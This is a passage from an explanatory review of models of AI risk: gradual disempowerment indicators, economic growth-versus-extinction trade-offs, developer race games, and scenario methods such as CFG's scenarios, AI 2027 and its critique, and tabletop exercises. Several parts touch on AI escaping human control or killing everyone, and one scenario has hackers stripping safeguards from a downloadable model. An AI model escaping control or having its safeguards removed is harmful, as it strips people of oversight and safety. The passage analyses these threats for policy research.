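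Jedlička is right that a model with no balancing loop is little help in predicting whether people will resist. His historical comparisons are, as he says, mainly heuristic, so they don't show how strong the resistance would be. In the small model above, opposition would raise b from 0.1, and the outcome would depend on whether b rose to 0.12 or to 0.25. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also expected early accidents to provoke a strong reaction, so this is partly the same disagreement as theirs. Resistance also wouldn't necessarily make the future safe, since a violent conflict over AI would itself be a harm.

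### Would institutions and owners adapt?

Institutions sometimes notice that people are losing a skill and act to counter the loss, which creates a balancing loop. For example, Park and colleagues mention that the US aviation regulator recommends more manual flying during the quieter parts of a flight. AI-free working days or examinations could serve the same purpose in other fields.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition puts anyone who keeps people involved at a disadvantage when AI is cheaper and faster. Countries face similar pressure from military rivals. Competitive pressure is hard for a single company to resist, but it is less of a problem where a regulator can bind all the competitors at once. Adaptation also seems more likely when failures are obvious. A plane crash leads to an investigation, but a ministry may look efficient even when its staff can no longer judge the advice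 they get from AI.

To test the related hope that AI will free people to develop other skills, Park and colleagues added a second skill to their model. Total capability rose slightly when people put all the time they saved into the skill that AI had not mastered, but both skills collapsed once AI was good at both. The hope therefore depends on AI continuing to do some valuable work badly.

People could also keep control by owning assets. If humans hold the shares in AI-run companies, they can live on the profits even if their labour is worth nothing. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy this way, but argue that wealth doesn't guarantee influence. Shareholders may have the legal right to replace a company's managers, but that right gives them little control if they can't understand what AI managers are doing. People with few assets would depend on the state instead.

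The danger of that dependence is debatable. Norway has remained a strong democracy with large oil revenues, although it was already one before it found the oil. The rentier comparison is therefore a reason to protect democratic institutions before AI income arrives, but it doesn't show that such income would destroy them.

### What could show that it is happening

Labour's share of national income is the most obvious economic indicator. Writing in January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the US and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. This suggests that large-scale replacement of human workers had not begun by then.

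But this indicator may lag, because influence could move to AI before income does. For example, a manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it still draws a salary. Wages can also mislead. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path, inspired by economists' simulations, on which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

They therefore propose measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content people create. Sahoo would add how often officials challenge AI's recommendations and how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs. A low rate of challenges would be ambiguous, though, because officials might have lost the ability to object or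 might be receiving good advice.

Existing evidence on delegation comes mostly from particular tasks. In studies that Park and colleagues cite, programmers accepted 30% of an AI assistant's suggestions at first and 34% after six months, and 42% of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. These results show that people sometimes defer to AI when they shouldn't, but they don't measure what share of society's important decisions AI makes.

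The evidence that delegation can reduce skill is better. Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a comparison group when they later sat an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the drop. In another study, 19 experienced doctors used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks, and their detection rate for a type of growth that can become cancerous was 21% lower when they then worked without it. These studies are short and cover few kinds of work, but they support one step in the causal accounts. The result with hints also suggests that the effect on skill depends a lot on how people use AI.

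Researchers have begun to look for disempowerment in ordinary conversations with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, looks at whether people end up with distorted beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. It doesn't treat taking advice from AI as harmful in itself. It describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. The number of harmful conversations therefore can't measure lost influence over the economy or the state, although a rising number might be an early sign of trouble. By contrast, the democracy index in the LEAP forecasts may show trouble late.

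Park and colleagues also recommend watching for general warning signs of a tipping point. A system close to one often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and its measurements fluctuate more. Detecting these signs requires frequent measurements over a long period. The school tests Park and colleagues used produced only seven results between 2003 and 2022, which is far too few.

The small model suggests measuring how often institutions take a function back after giving it to AI. Adoption works the same way in both of its futures, so counting new AI projects would not distinguish them. A record of the projects that organisations reversed, and of those they tried to reverse but couldn't, would show more directly whether people can still change course.

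## What do economic and game-theoretic models show?

In most models of slow societal change, people follow fixed rules, such as delegating more when others do. Economists instead start from what people want and work out what they would choose. Their models can therefore explain why well-informed people might accept some risk of catastrophe. These models can't show how large the risk is, because the modeller has to supply that number or the formula behind it.

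### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides how long society uses a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption, the goods and services people enjoy, by 10%, but also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Once society stops using the AI, the danger ends and people keep the standard of living they have reached.

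Another year is worthwhile if the extra consumption outweighs the lives put at risk. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. US estimates put the value of a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The planner should continue until

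v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life when consumption is c, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10%/1%, or 10. The planner starts because 6 is less than 10, and stops when growing wealth has raised the value of life to 10.

How long that takes depends on utility, the satisfaction people get from consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and v rises by one whenever the natural logarithm of consumption does. If today's consumption is 1, raising v from 6 to 10 requires

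c = e⁴ ≈ 55

T = 4/0.10 = 40 years

risk = 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

The planner would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to make the survivors 55 times richer. Economists describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a number called curvature, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a curvature of 2, satisfaction has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can raise, and v = 7c − 1. The calculation becomes

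7c − 1 = 10, so c ≈ 1.57

T = ln(1.57)/0.10 ≈ 4.5 years

risk = 1 − e^(−0.01 × 4.5) ≈ 4%

At a curvature of 1.5, the same method gives about 8%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. That is below 6, so the planner should never start, whatever the curvature.

Jones derived the stopping rule, but he calls the risk figures "completely made up". Lowering the yearly risk in the model can raise the total risk a planner accepts, because the planner continues for longer. If the yearly risk falls to 0.5%, a planner with logarithmic utility would continue for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%. With a utility curvature of 2, the same change would raise the accepted risk only from about 4% to 5%.

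Using a planner also hides disagreements between rich and poor. At a curvature of 2, someone with half the average US consumption would value a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. They would therefore accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, while the average person would accept at most 1.7%.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society either adopts the AI and faces all the danger at once, or keeps growing at 2% a year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction the planner should accept.

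| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | AI brings unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If satisfaction has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk of extinction. Longer lives justify much more risk, because medical advances and extinction both change people's chance of dying. In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a very generous assumption about what AI could do for medicine.

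Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. A follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added a pause. Its author later found a coding error, and in the corrected calculation a pause is the better choice in some cases. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse because it leaves no survivors and no later generations, so they would accept less risk than the table shows.

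### How much is safety worth?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending about 5% of national income annually to reduce the risk.

For comparison, Jones estimates that the US gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly through reduced economic activity, to address a death risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that a country can bear such a cost, although the pandemic was already killing people when governments acted.

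The 5% figure assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Removing only a tenth of it would be worth about 0.5% of national income a year. Nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk, so Jones tried many combinations of assumptions in a fuller model. Most of them justified spending at least 1% of national income a year, even if the planner placed no value on future generations. The case for some spending therefore holds without a view about the distant future, as long as the risk is large enough and money can reduce it.

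### Could faster growth make people safer?

In Jones's first model, stopping removes all the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. A society that stopped inventing would still face their risk every year, and any constant yearly risk eventually makes a catastrophe certain. Long-term survival therefore requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero.

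Suppose humanity must pass through two stages of technology before reaching safety. Each lasts 100 years, with a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.05% in the first and 0.2% in the second. The total risk is about 22%. If all technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to about 12%. People in the first stage would see progress making the world more dangerous, even though faster progress reduces the total risk.

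This example assumes that safety lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting it is that richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety. In their main model, the yearly risk is

δ = kAᵅxᵝ

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than sacrifice for safety, and k is a constant. New technology raises the risk if people change nothing else. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and devoted all further gains to safety would become safer.

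Under these assumptions, a poor society accepts more danger as its economy grows, but once it is richer it eventually spends enough to reduce that danger. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if curvature is above 1, the same property that made Jones's planner cautious.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation in which today's risk is 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Because they chose the inputs to match an often-quoted risk estimate and to make the risk peak in about 25 years, the simulation is not evidence that the danger will peak then.

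The argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe give a total risk of about 9.6%, whether they take ten years or twenty. If rushing doubles the risk of each experiment, the total rises to about 18%. Never running the experiments would be safer than either. Much of the concern about AI is about danger during development, since developers might release a system before they know how to control it.

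Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speed has an ambiguous effect on this type of risk. They also assume that governments choose the best safety policy and that technology advances across the board, so their result doesn't cover a world where AI speeds up but the means of controlling it do not. In the abstract of a December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. This is a much stronger argument against stopping all progress than against slowing a single dangerous technology.

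### What if the danger never ends?

The philosopher David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, doubts that the danger will soon pass. His paper *High risk, low reward* shows how much this matters to people who think preventing extinction is worth far more than anything else. They often believe that the risk this century is high and assume that a high risk makes prevention more valuable.

Thorstad starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is

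V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The cut lowers the risk by fr, and surviving this century is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because two effects of the starting risk cancel out. A high risk makes extinction more likely, but it also means that humanity would probably not survive many more centuries even if it were saved in this one.

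Thorstad finds that allowing the future to improve changes the value of reducing risk, but not enough to support the pessimist's argument. If each century's value grows in proportion to its distance from the present, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk per century, r, is 20%, and 50 centuries when r is 0.2%. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only about 0.56 of a century when r is 20%.

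Prevention is far more valuable if the danger is temporary, an assumption Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. The next table applies his formula to a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, assuming the risk falls to 0.1% per century once the danger ends.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Value of the cut, in centuries like this one |
|---|---|
| One century | 20 |
| Five centuries | 8.3 |
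| Twenty centuries | 0.4 |
| Forever | 0.1 |

Thorstad argues that the evidence for a short period of danger is poor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer their Kuznets curve partly as a reply, and they believe it withstands his criticism of an earlier draft. The curve gives a reason for risk to fall. But with the inputs in their simulation, the yearly risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. That is much slower than the sudden drop in the table, though other inputs would give a different rate.

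Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors lowers the calculated value of prevention further, perhaps enough to threaten the case for it. These objections concern the value of the far future, so they do much less to weaken Jones's argument for spending 1% of national income, which counts only people alive now.

### What automation does to output and wages

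Jones assumes that AI will bring 10% growth. Other economists have tried to work out where such growth would come from and who would receive the income. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide work into tasks of varying complexity. In their model, machines can do increasingly complex tasks as technology improves, until they may be able to do everything people can.

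Automation has two opposing effects on wages. It leaves people competing for fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. But the machines also make more of everything else, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether tasks are automated faster than capital, the supply of machines, grows.

A small version of the model shows both effects, using invented numbers. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. One unit of either does the same amount of work on an automated task. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, output Y and the wage w can be written as

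Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

w = Y²(1 − a)²/L²

With L fixed at 1, the results are:

| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 16 | 17 | 1 |

From the first row to the second, automation outpaces investment, and the wage falls by about 60% even though output rises. In the third row, investment has caught up and the wage is more than twice its original level. In the last row, machines can do every task, so people and machines are interchangeable. Output is then K + L, and a worker earns no more than a machine.

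Korinek and Suh derive these patterns from an assumption about how many very complex tasks exist. If task complexity has no limit and enough work remains too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If it has a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, and they may fall earlier. Nobody has measured the complexity of all possible work, and a period of rising wages would be compatible with both cases.

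The results also depend on other assumptions. Korinek and Suh find that automating research can raise the income of both workers and owners, but that a shortage of something machines can't produce, such as land, can worsen the fall in wages.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a feedback loop between automation and AI development. Investment buys computing power, which helps AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more computing power, so growth can accelerate. Because GATE also treats work as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over, the effect on wages should again depend on how fast automation proceeds and whether any tasks remain for people.

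One of GATE's most important inputs is the amount of computing power needed to automate a given share of work. If full automation needs a thousand times more computing power than expected, the delay is a little over six years if computing power triples every year, and about 26 years if it grows by 30% a year. GATE can optionally include investors who are unsure how much computing power automation requires and update their beliefs as they learn more.

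GATE's results describe what a well-meaning planner would do to maximize consumption over time, given limits on technology and investment. Real companies have other aims and may invest more or less than the planner would. Because the planner's goal is consumption, GATE is also a poor guide to harms that leave consumption high, including a loss of human control over the economy.

### When developers race

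Nobody has the power that these imaginary planners have. A company that pauses to make its AI safer may let a rival overtake it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In this model, each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures hostility between the teams.

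In one example, two teams each have a skill level between 0 and 2, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1). If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose full safety. Each has a 50% chance of winning, for an expected score of 0.5. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55%, but its expected score would fall to 0.55 × 0.9, or about 0.49.

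If each team knows only its own skill, both do best by setting safety at half their skill. When its rival follows this rule, a team with skill 1.2 and safety s wins with probability 1.2 − s. Its expected score is therefore s(1.2 − s), which is highest at s = 0.6. The winner's skill averages 1.33 and its safety 0.67, which leaves a 33% chance of disaster.

If both teams know each other's skill, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, because at any higher level the rival could win by cutting its own safety. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 42%.

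| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More rivals increase the danger in this example because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting safety. Less hostility between teams reduces the danger. If teams consider losing to a rival only half as bad as a disaster, the 33% figure falls to 19%.

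Neither result holds in every case. If skill ranges only from 0 to 1, teams know their own skill and hostility is just 0.1, adding a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 39% to 37.5%. The best of three teams is usually more skilled than the best of two, so it can take more precautions without falling behind.

The effect of knowing a rival's skill also depends on how close the race is. With skills of 1.3 and 1.2, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.65 if it knew only its own skill, but 0.1 if it also knew its rival's. With skills of 1.8 and 0.2, it would raise its safety level from 0.9 to 1 if it knew its rival's skill. Secrecy therefore improves safety most when rivals are nearly level, and it also improves safety on average in the two-team example.

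Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman derived the teams' choices, but they assumed that there is one prize, each team chooses its level of safety once, and safety work always slows a team down. These assumptions fit a race to a decisive technology better than they fit companies competing for the same customers over years. In a long competition, a careless company may lose sales, face lawsuits or have to stop and repair its systems.

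The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues compared short and long AI development races in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). They used evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread as others copy them. In their model, when a race can be won quickly, teams that ignore safety tend to do better, and regulation would benefit society under some conditions. In longer races, encouraging more risk would sometimes benefit society instead. A rule that suits one kind of race could therefore do harm in the other.

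*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, questions whether developers have to be trapped in a race. They list conditions that make cooperation easier, including trust, shared benefits and a small advantage from cheating. In a simple game that shows why this advantage matters, two companies each get 3 points if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Each company therefore does better by being careless, whatever the other does.

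Now suppose that legal liability reduces the careless company's gain from 4 to 2. Each company then does best by being as careful or careless as it expects the other to be. Inspections that let each company check the other's safety could make the careful outcome much easier to sustain. Checking a rival's safety is different from learning how close it is to winning.

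## How are scenarios used when probabilities cannot be trusted?

Governments have to plan for AI before economists and forecasters agree on what it will do. Without agreed probabilities, they can describe several possible futures and check how a policy would fare in each, as planners already do for energy supplies and climate change.

In an engineering risk model, a scenario is a single causal path from a hazard to a harm. In planning, the word usually means a description of how the wider world develops. This is easy to confuse with a forecast, which gives a probability, such as a 10% chance that AI can do most office work by 2030. Some planning scenarios are single detailed stories that follow one path event by event, whether or not their writers think it likely. Others are sets of contrasting futures, often without probabilities. A set is badly chosen if a plan that works in all of its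 futures fails in the real one.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built the five scenarios in *The future of AI* between August 2024 and April 2025. Each scenario has two endings. To build them, CFG listed 25 drivers of AI's future and kept nine that could change major decisions and were fairly independent of one another. It turned each driver into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, will agree to binding limits on AI development.

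Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. CFG looked at the answers two or three at a time and removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it ruled out a government-led AI race between the US and China in a world where AI doesn't speed up AI research, because neither government would have enough reason to race. That rule removes 128 combinations, and the four rules CFG gives as examples together leave 210. CFG then used its judgement to sort the remaining combinations into about ten groups.

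One of the consistency checks looks too strict. Unless there is a treaty, CFG ruled out any future in which a clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the American lead over China is less than a year. These conditions are compatible if the front-runner is Chinese.

CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It wanted to keep the set small and thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. It didn't consider the omitted futures unlikely, so their absence from the set is not evidence against them.

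Twenty outside experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. CFG had assumed that a state-backed AI race would end in open conflict. Some of the experts suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, so the finished scenario has an ending for each outcome.

The Plateau scenario shows how the same beginning can lead to two different endings. By 2026, AI companies are running short of good training data and investors are losing interest. In 2027, the leading company gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, and AI becomes a cheap and useful everyday tool. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards and launch a wave of attacks.

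CFG considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it. The ten endings aren't assumed to be equally likely, so if three of them were disasters, that wouldn't imply a 30% chance of disaster.

According to CFG, the UK government used the same method of combining drivers for its AI scenarios for 2030. CFG's scenarios run slightly later, in one case to 2032, but both sets cover a short period compared with the decades over which some harms could build up. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes eight scenarios for how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, might change the balance of power between countries. They all start from AGI's arrival, so a government could use them to prepare for AGI, but it would need a scenario like Plateau to test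 whether its plans make sense if AGI never comes.

The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* warns that countries could decline because they adopt AI too slowly, and that people could lose their place in decision-making because they adopt too much of it. A plan that deals with one of these dangers could make the other worse.

### One story, month by month

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, follows a single path in much more detail. In it, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. They also advised CFG, so CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* are not fully independent.

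In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the AI 2027 team had seen no good scenarios that tried to follow events from start to finish. The team extrapolated trends in AI progress and ran more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. Hundreds of people also reviewed the text, although some saw only parts of it. The team published the scenario in April 2025 with five research supplements.

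*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, explains that the year in the story's title was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely for AGI to arrive. Their medians were later. When the story was published, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2028, and Lifland by 2031. The mode and the median can easily differ. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 10% to each of the next three years and smaller amounts to every year after that, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030.

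### The dispute over the timeline model

One of the supplements estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of its two models starts from METR's measurements of task length, but uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%. It sets this length at 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumes it doubles in 4.5 months.

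Lifland and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic gave roughly a 40% chance that the doublings would keep getting faster, with each taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The two forecasters disagreed about how long a task a superhuman coder would have to handle. The table leaves out the model's other adjustments.

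| Length of task AI must handle | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | About 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | About 16 | 72 months | 37 months |
| Any length, however long | Unlimited | Never | 45 months |

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal (2025), bases a detailed criticism on the last row. On the faster curve, AI can handle tasks of any length after 45 months, whatever task length it starts from. When someone changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's forecasts still peaked in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

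There were other problems. The model further accelerated every curve, including the one labelled "exponential", to account for AI's help with AI research. The team's preferred model appeared to rely on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the code used dates the forecasters had estimated themselves. A graph the team had shared widely did not come from either model.

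To show how little could be concluded from the data, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible argument for trusting some of METR's results over others. Their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments and paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for faster doublings and accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. They still thought there was a serious possibility that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland's revised models gave this roughly a 25% to 40% chance, with median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030.

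Their main defence was that some important influences on AI progress can't yet be measured, so a forecaster has to estimate them or leave them out. They also thought publishing the least bad model available would let other people improve on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger's reply to titotal, accepts much of the criticism but defends the use of imperfect models.

Publishing the code helped, since titotal could not have found most of these faults without it. But the forecast depends heavily on a curve and inputs that two experts chose by intuition, so the simulation adds little evidence to their judgement.

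By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to early 2035, partly because of corrections to the model. Several newspapers reported this as a delay to a confident prediction of 2027, some of them by comparing the old modal year with a new median. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

### Why detail persuades

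Each event added to a story can only make the whole story less likely, as with a chain of premises. If a story has 24 monthly events and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them happen is about 8%.

Readers often find a scenario more likely when it includes more events, because each event seems to explain the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked some professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations could also break down without an invasion.

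Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks. In titotal's view, the scenario may have spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. A casual reader could easily have thought the graphs supported the plot, when they dealt mainly with dates.

The low probability of the full story isn't a good reason to dismiss its warning, though. The story could be wrong about every month of 2027, and people could still lose control of AI in 2031. The warning depends on the combined probability of all the stories that end in the same way, which may be far higher than the probability of any one of them. Detail also makes a claim easier to criticise. Someone who writes only that "AI might escape human control" can skip the question of who would notice and what they would do, but a month-by-month story has to include an answer, so readers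 can say which step they don't believe.

### Putting people in the roles

In a role-playing exercise, the participants decide what the characters do, so they can make choices that the organisers would never have written into a story.

*RAND's Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions that RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members during a cybersecurity crisis. In the first turn, criminals were carrying out attacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed. In the second, the criminals could also use an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. This removed the leverage the officials had had in the first turn and gave them a chance to see which of their plans depended on a developer they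 could influence.

Intelligence Rising is a more competitive game, in which players run governments and AI companies and choose over several turns which technologies to develop. The people who run it report that races between players tend to be destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on cooperation.

Organisers of such games can record what players decide, the reasons they give and where they get stuck. The same six issues dominated all three RAND sessions. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate crises would provide, because every group faced the same script.

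If players raced each other in nine games out of ten, it would not follow that a real race was 90% likely. The rules may reward racing, much as the payoffs in a formal race model do. Players also have hours to make decisions that might take months in reality, and they know that nobody will get hurt. Some may take risks just to see what happens.

A single session can still expose a practical gap. Ministers might discover that nobody in the room has the power to shut down a data centre, which is worth fixing however unlikely that particular crisis is.

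### Choosing a policy without choosing a forecast

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed, replaces a handful of written futures with thousands of simulated ones. *RAND's Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water, energy and coastal planning among the method's uses.

The analyst starts with several possible policies and a fairly simple model of their effects. A computer runs each policy through many combinations of the uncertain inputs. The analyst then looks for the conditions under which each policy does badly, changes the policy to cope with them and runs the model again. RAND's *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* gives an example from sustainable development. In its simulation, growth in population and wealth increases pollution over the century while new technology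 reduces it, and the analysts look for near-term policies that work well whichever effect is stronger.

One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between what a policy costs in a given future and what the best available policy would have cost in that future. The following example uses invented costs to compare a government's options of acting early on AI or waiting.

| | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
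|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | 0 | 20 | 100 | |
| Cost of acting early | 15 | 10 | 40 | |
| Regret from waiting | 0 | 10 | 60 | **60** |
| Regret from acting early | 15 | 0 | 0 | **15** |

If progress is fast, waiting leads to losses of 100 and acting early to losses of 40, so a government that waited would have a regret of 60. Acting early leads to a regret of at most 15, which occurs if progress is slow and the precautions weren't needed. A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret should therefore act early, and it can decide this without estimating how likely fast progress is.

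The table can also help the government find a better policy. Suppose it could prepare now but impose strict rules only if a warning sign appeared. If this policy cost 5, 12 and 50 in the three futures, the regrets would be 5, 2 and 10, so the largest regret would fall from 15 to 10. But the policy depends on spotting the sign in time. If the government missed it, and fast progress therefore cost 90 instead of 50, the largest regret would be 50.

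### What the table still assumes

The table contains no probabilities, but its result depends on which futures the analyst includes. The result would reverse if the table also had a future in which AI stalls, where waiting causes no loss and early rules cause a loss of 70 by blocking useful products. The largest regret from acting early would then be 70, compared with 60 from waiting. An analyst who leaves that future out because it seems too far-fetched is making a judgement about its probability.

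The costs are also assumptions. A cost of 100 for waiting under fast progress depends on how much damage AI would do and how much of it early action would prevent. Much of the disagreement among the forecasters is about these two questions.

The rule also ignores probabilities when people have some idea of them. If slow progress had an 80% chance, medium 15% and fast 5%, waiting would cost 8 on average and acting early 15.5. A government confident in those figures might reasonably wait, but one that suspected the chance of fast progress could be 5% or 50% would have more reason to consider regret.

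Analysts can instead look for a policy that is good enough in as many futures as possible, an approach known as robust satisficing. If any cost up to 45 is acceptable, acting early passes in all three of the original futures and waiting passes in two. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the case for this approach and raises, as one concern, that it may implicitly rely on the probabilities it is supposed to avoid. This can happen when analysts count futures. If an analyst simulates 900 versions of slow progress and 100 of fast progress, a policy that works only under slow progress will pass 90% of the time because of how the analyst chose the sample.

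### Applications to AI

Some writers on AI policy make a similar argument without a simulation. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) argues that the case for starting to act on AI and jobs is the same whether AI eliminates jobs, changes them gradually or creates new ones. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the US, whatever course AI takes, to focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open rather than on winning or slowing the race to AGI. Readers can judge the reasoning, but they can't calculate the possible regret from either policy because neither paper states the losses in each future.

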